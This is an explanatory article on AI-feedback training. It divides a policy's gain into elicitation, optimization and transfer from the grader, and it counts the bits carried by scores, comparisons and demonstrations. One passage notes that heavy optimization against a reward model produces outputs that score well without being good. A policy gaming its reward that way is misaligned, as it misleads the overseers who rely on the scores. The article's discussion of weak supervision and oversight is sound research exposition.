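# How much of a gain from AI feedback comes from the grader's own knowledge

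## AI feedback and the three sources of a gain

AI feedback is a way of training a language model in which another model, rather than a person, judges the outputs. Developers use it late in building a chatbot or coding assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores, compares or comments on its outputs is called the grader. This training usually improves the policy. When the grader is larger or better informed than the policy, as it often is, part of the improvement may come from things the grader knew and the policy did not. A benchmark score can't show how large that part is, because both knowledge from the grader and skill gained by practice raise it.

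### The training loop

A round of training starts with a prompt. The policy samples one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, and the grader judges them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs like those judged good more likely and outputs like those judged bad less likely. This process repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

The grader's judgment can take several forms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed the grader a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. They recorded the probabilities the grader gave to the replies "1" and "2". Because models tend to favour one position, they then asked again with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results. In a second version, the grader rated a single output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted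 by the probability the grader gave to each. A grader can also write its criticism in words.

What the algorithm does with the resulting number is easiest to see in a small case. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". For each question the policy gave eight answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of the eight. Above-average answers became more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all eight earned the same reward, the reward gave no push in any direction. So the candidates all come from the policy, and the grader's influence on them is limited to selection. (Over many rounds this is less restrictive than it sounds, because an answer that was rare at the start can become common.)

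### Imitation, rewards and preferences

Before any grading, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, which is plain imitation of good answers. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a target response and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

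which is small when the policy finds the target responses likely. People can write the targets, or another model can. In the second case that model is a teacher and the procedure is a form of distillation. Nobody would be surprised to find a teacher's knowledge in the policy afterwards, since its answers were the training data. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separate the teacher's job from the grader's (they say "critic") and from that of the evaluator, which measures the policy once training is over. The separation is worth keeping, because one and the same model, GPT-4 for instance, has often done all of these jobs in a single experiment.

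Comparisons give the policy less to copy. They became popular because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey. To turn comparisons into something an algorithm can maximize, developers fit a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

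$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. A gap of zero means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means the better response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, that is, minimizing

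$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward model's score for a single response has no meaning by itself.

The policy then trains to earn high reward, with a brake:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

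The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood after SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is only an approximation, and enough optimization against it will produce outputs that score well without being good. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives this reason for applying the penalty at every token.

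This objective has an exact solution, and the solution says something about where a gain can come from:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the old policy with its outputs reweighted. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy is right about 45% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.2$ about 94%. If the grader cannot tell the right answer from the wrong ones, the rewards are equal and the figure stays at 10%. And if the reference model never produces the right answer, no reward of any size helps. Both factors in the formula have to contribute, the policy through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the grader through $r$, which is why the credit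 for the result is hard to divide.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the same formula backwards. If every reward function has an optimal policy, then a policy also implies a reward, namely $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt that term cancels. What remains is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio; call it $s_\theta(x,y)$. Putting it in the place of $r_\phi$ in the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

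$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

DPO requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with the most weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward currently ranks incorrectly. The grader contributes only one label per pair, which carries at most one bit of information.

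### From human labels to AI labels

All of these methods began with people as the judges. InstructGPT's recipe of SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a model's in *Constitutional AI*. They first had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. Then they had a model choose between pairs of answers according to one of about ten written principles, fitted a preference model to the choices, and trained the policy against it. They still used human labels for helpfulness.

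Lee and colleagues provided the missing direct comparison between AI and human feedback. On summarization, human raters preferred the policy trained with AI feedback to the SFT baseline 71% of the time and the policy trained with human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. However, their main grader was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, while their policy was the extra-small version, and they note that fitting a reward model to AI labels can count as a form of distillation. But they also got a gain when the grader was the same checkpoint that the policy started from, and it is hard to see what knowledge the grader could have passed on in that case.

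Current systems mix these sources further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's model family, describes using the policy network to grade outputs against written criteria on tasks with no simple automatic check. Reinforcement learning improves the network's grading along with its answering. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialist models into one, so the finished model's scores reflect practice, self-grading and copying together.

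### Four runs, three differences

In principle, researchers can separate the three sources by training the same policy several times and changing only the grader's knowledge. They would keep the starting weights, prompts, algorithm, number of updates and evaluator fixed.

| Run | What the policy trains on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | Nothing | The untrained policy |
| U | A signal with no information about the task | A reward that depends on a coin flip |
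| E | An informative grader that knows no more about the task than the policy | The policy's own most frequent answer, used as the answer key |
| F | The full grader | A stronger model, or one with the worked solution in view |

Let each letter also stand for the score that its run reaches on new test questions. Then the total gain splits exactly:

$$F - B = \underbrace{(U-B)}_{\text{elicitation}} + \underbrace{(E-U)}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{(F-E)}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

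The elicitation gain, U minus B, is the improvement that training brings out even though the signal carries no information about the task. Similarly, someone who hasn't played the guitar for years may get better after an hour of playing at a party, even if people clap at random. This may also happen with language models. Yue and Vance cite earlier work in which some gains survived random or even incorrect rewards. A gain from random rewards is slightly odd, because in the simplest algorithms a reward that is independent of the answer pushes the weights in directions that cancel out on average. A gain in run U therefore points to some other feature of the procedure, and it would be a mistake to assume the gain is zero without doing the run.

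The optimization gain, E minus U, comes from an informative grader with no extra knowledge. Similarly, a cook can improve a soup without outside advice by making it six ways, tasting all six, and keeping the best recipe. This works for a language model because a single answer does not show everything the model can do. Its answers vary between samples, and its most common answer is often better than its first. Recognizing a good answer may also be easier than producing one.

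The transfer gain, F minus E, is the part of the gain that disappears without the better-informed grader. For example, a student of Spanish guesses whether each noun takes *el* or *la*, and a tutor says only "right" or "wrong". After a few weeks the student knows that it is *la mano*, an exception to the usual pattern. The student learned this from the tutor, even though the tutor never stated it.

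A grader of the same size as the policy does not necessarily satisfy the definition of E, because it may know different things. In Lee and colleagues' same-size experiment on summarization, the grader was a general instruction-tuned model, while the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. For that reason, they decline to call it strict self-improvement. The safest grader is a copy of the starting policy, or a vote among the policy's own samples.

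Yue and Vance's trivia experiments come close to this comparison. For their run of type E, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy before training. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, right or wrong; otherwise only "I don't know" was rewarded. For type F, one of their graders was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger model. Results are on a scale where 100 means every answer is right and "I don't know" scores 50. Averaged across two models and three question sets, the untrained policies scored 66.7, the policies trained with their own vote as grader scored 69.9, and the policies trained with Sonnet as grader scored 71.9. So roughly three fifths of the gain under Sonnet (3.2 of 5.2 points) needed no knowledge from Sonnet. The comparison has no run of type U, so we can't tell how much of the 3.2 points came from elicitation and how much from optimization.

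The gains vary a good deal around these averages. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Sonnet and the policy's own vote gave equal results, so the transfer gain was zero. For the same model on NQ-open, its own vote produced no gain and Sonnet added about four points, so the whole gain was transfer. Some of these results come from very few runs. When Yue and Vance tracked individual questions, they found that Sonnet's knowledge accounted for less than one extra corrected answer per hundred. The rest of the two-point average transfer gain came from when the policy chose to say it didn't know.

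Transfer can be much larger when the grader is present during the test. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports on models that make up to ten attempts at a problem, with no change to their weights. The models retried without guidance, with comments from the same model, or with comments from another model, which resemble conditions U, E and F respectively. Self-written comments changed final accuracy by between −1.2 and +8.7 points relative to unguided retries, depending on the task. Comments from the best available teacher added 9.2 to 16.6 points. Picking the best teacher for each student inflates that last range somewhat, but the gap is still wide, because a comment at test time addresses the problem being scored, while a grader used only in training can help only through what the policy has generalized from its judgments.

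### The split depends on the order

The three gains always add up to the total, but the size of each depends on the order in which the factors are added. Suppose a policy fails ten of a hundred test questions through careless slips that either its own majority vote or a stronger grader would fix. In the order B, U, E, F, those ten questions count toward optimization, because run E fixes them before the stronger grader is introduced. If the grader's knowledge were added first, all ten would count toward transfer and none toward optimization. Both accounts are correct, because the two sources overlap and the shared part is credited to whichever is added first.

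Sharma and colleagues found a real example of this. Feedback from GPT-4 improved policies substantially when their SFT data came from the weaker GPT-3.5, but the same kind of feedback added little when GPT-4 had written the SFT data.

The order B, U, E, F is a convention chosen to credit the grader's knowledge only with gains that simpler explanations cannot account for. It also counts as transfer any gain that depends on both the grader's knowledge and the other effects of training, such as a fact from the grader that the policy retains only because it had first learned to produce the right kind of answer. A transfer gain of nine points therefore means that nine points would be lost without the better-informed grader, not that the grader's knowledge would have produced nine points without the training.

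### Why the source of a gain matters

A gain that comes mostly from transfer shrinks as the policy catches up with the grader, and stops when no better-informed grader exists. This limit is a distant concern for a small company that trains a small model under a large one. A developer with the strongest model anywhere faces it from the start, because the only graders available are people, automatic checks and models that know no more than the policy. Claims that models can improve themselves are about elicitation and optimization, so an experiment with a stronger grader is poor evidence for them, however large the gain.

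The same issue arises in oversight. Bai and colleagues developed AI feedback partly because systems were starting to match or exceed people on some tasks, so supervision would need help from other AIs. They added the condition that the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to that of the system it supervises. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies what happens if this condition fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reviews that research among other safety techniques. The hypothesis is that a strong model can end up better than the weak supervisor that trained it, and experiments have supported it on some tasks but not others. Any improvement beyond the supervisor's level has to come from abilities the strong model already had. Dung and Mai similarly say that in today's standard pipeline, models learn most capabilities in pretraining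 and later training merely elicits them. If that is right, weak graders may be able to produce large gains. But if published gains from AI feedback are mostly transfer from the grader, they are very little evidence of what a weak grader can do.

Knowing the source of a gain is also useful in practice. If the gain is mostly transfer, a developer may do better to skip the grading and fine-tune directly on the grader's answers. If it is mostly elicitation, a better prompt might produce the same gain without any training. Both alternatives are easy to try, but only a developer who suspects the source of the gain will think of them.

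Transferring knowledge from one model to another is useful, and DeepSeek did it openly when it merged its specialists into a single model, but it is a mistake to credit the resulting gain to the training method. Suppose a team reports that its new algorithm adds ten points, using a much stronger model as the grader. Another team adopts the algorithm with a grader no better than its policy and gains three points. The algorithm may be sound and every number in the report accurate, but neither team could have known how much of the ten-point gain would remain after the change of grader without a run of type E, repeated often enough to distinguish the effect from training noise.

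## How many bits scores, comparisons and token probabilities carry

A grader's knowledge can reach the policy only through the signal that the training algorithm uses. A pass or fail grade carries at most one bit per output, so nearly all of the grader's knowledge never reaches the policy. This limit rules out some explanations of a gain, because they require more information than the signal can carry.

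### The ceiling on each signal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. An answer that was nearly certain in advance carries less. The entropy of a signal $R$ averages this over its possible values $r$:

$$H(R) = -\sum_r P(r)\,\log_2 P(r).$$

For a grade on an output that passes with probability $p$, this becomes

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

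which is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. A signal with $n$ possible values has the most entropy when all of them are equally likely, and then it has $\log_2 n$ bits.

Entropy limits what the signal can convey about the grader's knowledge. If $Z$ stands for that knowledge, then

$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R\mid Z) \le H(R).$$

The left side is the mutual information, the amount by which seeing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training with written comments on each step of a solution, uses this inequality to argue that scores are a bottleneck, since solutions with different mistakes can get the same score. The term $H(R\mid Z)$ measures noise. A grader that gives the wrong verdict at random one time in ten loses 0.47 bits to noise, so its grades carry only 0.53 bits each even when half the outputs pass.

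| Signal | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on one output | 1 bit |
| Choice of the better of two outputs | 1 bit |
| Whole-number score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Pass or fail on each of eight outputs | 8 bits |
| Full ranking of eight outputs | 15.3 bits |
| One token of a demonstration | about 16 bits |
| A demonstration of 500 tokens | about 8,000 bits |

Most signals carry well below these maxima. A comparison carries a full bit only if the policy had no idea which output would win. If the policy could already predict the winner with 88% confidence, the comparison carries about half a bit. Comparisons also overlap. Eight outputs make 28 different pairs, but if the comparisons are consistent, a single ranking determines them all. There are only $8! = 40{,}320$ possible rankings, so the 28 comparisons together carry at most about 15.3 bits.

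The token figure comes from Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11. Late in pretraining, a model predicts text so well that the next token provides only about 3 bits of new information, and on typical fine-tuning data the figure is nearer 1. A 500-token solution therefore provides between 500 and 1,500 bits in practice, hundreds of times more than a grade on the same solution. A teacher that supplies its probabilities for the whole vocabulary can convey even more at each position, because they also show how likely every alternative is under the teacher.

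Finer scores can also carry more bits. Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Written critiques can carry far more bits than any of these scores, for the same reason that demonstrations can.

### A secret four-digit code

Suppose the task is to open a lock with a four-digit code that the grader knows and the policy doesn't. With 10,000 possible codes, the code contains $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.3$ bits of information. A demonstration provides all 13.3 bits. A pass/fail grade on a first blind guess provides $H(0.0001)$, about 0.0015 bits, or one nine-thousandth as much, because the guess will almost certainly fail and a failure eliminates only one code. Even a policy that never repeated a guess would need about 5,000 guesses on average.

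The policy can learn the code much faster from more detailed feedback. If the grader reports how many digits are right, the first guess yields 1.16 bits, and the policy can find the code in a few dozen guesses by changing one digit at a time. A teacher that gives its probabilities for all ten digits at each position reveals the whole code on the first guess, provided that wrong digits earlier in the guess don't distort its probabilities for later positions. If the teacher gives only the probabilities of the digits that the policy wrote, the policy learns which of the four are right, which yields 1.9 bits. On-policy distillation from a stronger teacher can convey so much information because the teacher scores each token of the policy's own text.

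Now suppose the policy has already narrowed the code to four candidates it considers equally likely. A demonstration then provides only 2 bits, and a grade on one candidate provides $H(0.25)$, or about 0.81 bits. The demonstration's advantage has fallen from a factor of 9,000 to a factor of 2.5, although the grader hasn't changed.

A policy that answers a question correctly with probability $p$ needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to become certain of a correct answer. This is modest even for hard questions, at 13.3 bits when $p$ is one in 10,000 and 20 bits when it is one in a million. But a right-or-wrong score carries only $H(p)$ bits per attempt on average, and $H(p)$ shrinks almost in proportion to $p$, so scores transfer very little about answers the policy almost never tries.

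It may seem that this argument overlooks the training update, which changes billions of weights at a time and so looks as if it could hold far more than one bit. The AI company Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) has a short proof that it can't, at least for the usual algorithms. In the simplest of them, the update after one output is

$$G = S \cdot A,$$

where $S$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that output more likely, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning the reward minus the average reward. $S$ contains billions of numbers, but all of them follow from the policy and the text it wrote. Only the single number $A$ depends on the grader, so the update can carry no more information about the grader's standards than the entropy of $A$. The proof is specific to this family of algorithms. Thinking Machines note that a system that also learned to predict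 its environment's responses could take in much more per attempt.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, study how much information a given level of performance requires. They use bandits, the standard model of a learner that repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward. Their "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the smallest mutual information between the unknown environment and the chosen action that achieves that level on average. With a finite number of actions, it is at most the logarithm of that number. For the lock, the maximum is 13.3 bits however detailed the grader's scores are, and any further detail doesn't help in choosing a code. With infinitely many actions whose values are unrelated, the average bit-equivalent after $T$ attempts is at most $\log T$, so a thousand attempts support at most 10 bits' worth of improvement.

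Real tasks are easier than this because their parts are related. Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit in which each action combines many components, and a component's value carries over to every action that contains it. A learner in this bandit can keep acquiring useful information at a steady rate. Similarly, a language model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may start to solve hard ones that it had always failed. A grader's scores on one set of questions can therefore help the policy reach answers it has never given if they teach it a general habit, but they can't supply an isolated fact this way.

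### How small the trained change can be

If grades carry so little, the change that they make to the weights should fit in a small space. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ of the model and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, determines how much information the correction can store. At rank 1, the smallest setting, an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million trainable parameters.

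Thinking Machines trained this model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each, so at one bit per sample the run could deliver at most 320,000 bits. The true figure must be lower, since a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time yields only 0.47 bits per sample. An adapter with 3 million parameters has more than enough capacity for this, and rank-1 adapters did match full fine-tuning. But in supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind at a point that depended on their rank, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through 5.3 million episodes, which at one bit each gives at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that result as well.

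These experiments show that 3 million numbers are enough, but not how many are necessary. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer. Its method, TinyLoRA, trains only a few coefficients, which adjust the whole model through fixed random matrices. Training 13 coefficients, or 26 bytes, brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

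The size of that gain is uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained score as 76% in their text, but their table lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.2% for the larger one. If the table is right, the improvement would be about 3 points rather than 15. Their results on harder material are more convincing. Training 13 coefficients on difficult competition-style problems raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, training 196 raised it to 53.2, and full fine-tuning reached 55.2. The untrained and full fine-tuning scores come from an earlier study, so small differences in testing may affect the comparison.

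In the GSM8K run, the policy wrote four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes and received about 90,000 grades. The 13 coefficients can hold only 208 bits, so the weights could take in no more than that from the grades. This is far too little to store the answers to 7,500 problems or the rules of arithmetic, so the ability to solve the problems must already have been in the model. Qwen models also needed fewer coefficients than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

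A third line of evidence comes from compressing the change after training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, wanted a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would do well on new questions from the same source. Their idea is that a change which takes $C$ bits to describe is one of roughly $2^C$ possible changes. If that number is small relative to the amount of training data, the change is unlikely to have succeeded on the training questions by luck. With $m$ questions, $n$ sampled answers to each and a pass/fail grade, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

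$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{training accuracy} - \Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is small, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in the ordinary way, distilled the result into a second copy with only 3,984 adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The final descriptions took 3,426 bits for programming, 3,710 for general knowledge, 7,726 for mathematics and 7,987 for writing database queries. The largest is just under a kilobyte, about as much as a long paragraph of plain text. For mathematics, with 456,285 questions and 64 answers to each, the formula subtracts about 9 points at 95% confidence.

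The compressed models kept 84 to 97% of the accuracy of the models they came from, and their guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the untrained model's accuracy. On database queries, the untrained model scored 4% and the compressed one 64%, so less than a kilobyte was enough to store a 60-point gain. Some of that gain probably came from learning the required answer format, which the task enforced strictly.

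When Zhu and colleagues trained the tiny adapter directly on pass/fail rewards, it earned about 10% less reward than it did under distillation in the same number of steps. The adapter had the same capacity both times, so a richer signal can get a model to a small change sooner, even when a poorer one could in principle specify the same change.

### Why so few bits can do so much

Ord concludes from the same arithmetic that reasoning models gain very little information per token from reinforcement learning. A model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single grade, so it gains less than 0.0001 bits per token, compared with about 3 in pretraining. For agents that write a million tokens per task, the gap approaches a factor of a million. Yet reinforcement learning works, often within a few hundred steps. Ord's best guess in 2025 was that it makes models much better at the tasks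 they train on but does little to broaden their abilities. He also cautions that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others.

Some bits are worth more than others, which seems to explain most of the puzzle. Nearly all of the information in a demonstration concerns its wording, such as whether the author wrote "so" or "therefore", or which of two sums came first. Morris and colleagues argue that in supervised training the policy has no way to separate the features that matter from the rest, so it has to absorb all of them. In reinforcement learning, the features that lead to success coincide with high rewards across many samples, while the rest vary at random and cancel out. Their supervised results fit this account. With 13 coefficients, supervised training reached 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000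 times larger to do equally well. Comparing the two methods by bits per token therefore means comparing a lot of information about text with a little information about success.

Counting tokens can also overstate how much information the feedback carries. When a developer fine-tunes a policy to imitate its own successful answers, the only new information is which answers passed, because the policy wrote the answers itself. Every token is a training target, though, so a token count makes the signal look thousands of times larger than a grade.

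A few bits can also produce a large gain by letting the policy use an ability it already has. For example, a policy might solve 90% of a set of problems but score zero because it writes its answers as words and the test accepts only digits. One bit, "use digits", raises its score to 90%. If the policy had no way of knowing what the test accepts, that bit had to come from the grader, and all 90 points count as transfer gain. So the ceiling on bits limits how many separate things a grader can teach, but not the size of the resulting gain.

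Obscure facts are at the opposite extreme, because each one requires its own bits and learning one doesn't help with the next. This may be why Sonnet's knowledge corrected so few individual answers in Yue and Vance's trivia experiments.

This dependence on existing ability is also why nobody uses pass/fail grades to teach language to a randomly initialized network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a network has a one in $10^{25}$ chance of producing a particular five-token answer. Pretraining has to supply the many bits that raise $p$ to a level where grades carry information, and reinforcement learning can then supply the few that remain.

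### Information that computation can create

All of this arithmetic uses Shannon's notion of information, which assumes a receiver with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, nobody can gain information by thinking. The data processing inequality states this formally: if $Y$ results from any processing of $X$, then for every quantity $W$,

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the success of reinforcement learning is puzzling. A reward model fitted to preference data can lose information from that data but can't add any, and sampling from the policy adds none either. Training directly on the data should therefore do at least as well, yet reinforcement learning with a reward model often does better. They found the most support for an explanation based on what they call the generation-verification gap, which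 means that on many problems a simple rule can recognize a good answer even though producing one is complicated. The preference data are enough to learn the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then narrows its search to policies that score well under it.

Such an explanation depends on the learner's computing power being limited, so it needs a measure of information that takes the limit into account. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that a learner can actually use. Define $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ as the lowest average surprise about $Y$ that any rule in $\mathcal V$ achieves when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ as the lowest it achieves when it sees nothing. The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the difference:

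$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For example, a message encrypted with a known public key contains all the information in the original in Shannon's sense, because unlimited computing power would break the code. But an ordinary reader can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Decryption increases the usable information through computation alone.

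Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies their measure to testing datasets, says instead that processing makes existing information more usable but creates none. The difference is mostly one of wording, but the more cautious wording is better for dividing credit. When a policy improves by working something out, its starting knowledge already implied the result, and training added the work of deriving it.

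Usable information concerns one particular thing to be predicted. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much a limited learner can get out of data in general. They look for the program $P$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, counting both the program's own length and the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data:

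$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}.$$

The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The remaining surprise looks random to this learner. The paper's leading example is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and self-play alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, although its weights take up megabytes. But the weights contain a lot of information for an observer who can't rerun the training.

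Computation doesn't always produce something worth learning, though. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. The three rules were almost equally short and ran for the same number of steps. The first produced regular patterns that the model learned quickly, and the second produced output so chaotic that the model learned nothing. With the third, the model's predictions kept improving with more training, and the epiplexity was high. A policy that practises against a grader may see any of these three results, so even though practice can create usable knowledge, it may not have done so in a given run.

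### A proof checker and an answer key

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A basic one contains rules of inference but no theorems. Suppose a policy writes a hundred attempts at a proof, the checker accepts one, and training makes that one more likely. After many rounds with many statements, the policy can prove theorems that it almost never proved before, even though the checker contained none of them.

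The checker contributed no information in Shannon's sense, because each verdict follows from the axioms and the text of the attempt. A policy that had both, along with unlimited computing power, would know every verdict in advance. The actual policy can't foresee the verdicts, so each one provides up to 0.08 bits at a success rate of one in a hundred. Becoming certain of a valid proof takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. The rest of the proof, which may be hundreds of tokens long, comes from the policy. Finzi and colleagues cite mathematicians who derive new results from axioms as a case that the classical measures miss, and the trained policy is another such case.

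Unlike the verdict on a proof, the four-digit code can't be worked out by thinking, however long the policy has. The training algorithm processes grades on the code and verdicts on a proof in the same way, and each carries at most one bit. The gain belongs under optimization if the policy could have worked out the grade itself given enough time, as with the proof. Otherwise, the knowledge came from the grader.

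The condition "given enough time" may not hold in experiments. Suppose that in a run of type E, researchers replace the checker with the policy's own quick opinion of its proofs. Some of those opinions will be wrong, so the gain will shrink, and the loss will be counted as transfer in $F-E$ even though the checker had no theorems to pass on. Most of the difference might vanish if the policy had time to check its proofs line by line. A transfer gain measured against a quick self-grader therefore includes the effect of limited computing time.

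With multiple-choice questions, we can calculate exactly how much information right-or-wrong grades carry. Suppose a policy has no idea which of four options is right. The grade on its first guess carries 0.81 bits. If that guess is wrong, the second grade carries 0.92 bits, and if the second guess is also wrong, the third grade carries 1 bit. Weighted by how often the policy needs each grade, these add up to 2 bits, the full content of the answer key for that question. A policy that fails three times has learned the answer even though none of its guesses was marked right. Over 10,000 such questions, elimination can transfer up to 20,000 bits of the key. Those bits may not help on a test made of new questions, so a grader can pass on a lot of information and still produce a transfer gain of zero.

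Whether elimination transfers knowledge in the stricter sense depends on the question. The policy had no other way to learn the year of an obscure treaty, so those 2 bits came from the key, but it could have calculated the value of an integral, so there the key only saved computation. The grades are identical in both cases, so counting bits can't distinguish them. Replacing the key with the policy's own majority vote can distinguish them, because the vote may recover the integral but will do no better than chance on the treaty.

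## Preference labels from a model stronger than the original teacher

In 2023, developers trained many open chatbots in two steps. They first fine-tuned a policy on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4, a much better model. The second step usually raised scores a lot, and the gain was credited to AI feedback, but that step also introduced a more knowledgeable teacher. In early 2024, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the policy would have done just as well by imitating GPT-4's answers, with no preference training.

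### GPT-4 as teacher and as grader

They took about 46,000 single prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations with answers from GPT-3.5, and got new answers to them from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The policies were pretrained models of the time from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

For preference training, each policy first imitated a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 or Claude then chose between two answers to each of the remaining prompts, and the policy trained on those choices with DPO. Policies trained only by imitation used the teacher's answers to all of the prompts. Using only 10% for imitation did little harm, because in a test with Llama 7B the first tenth of the data gave most of the benefit of imitation.

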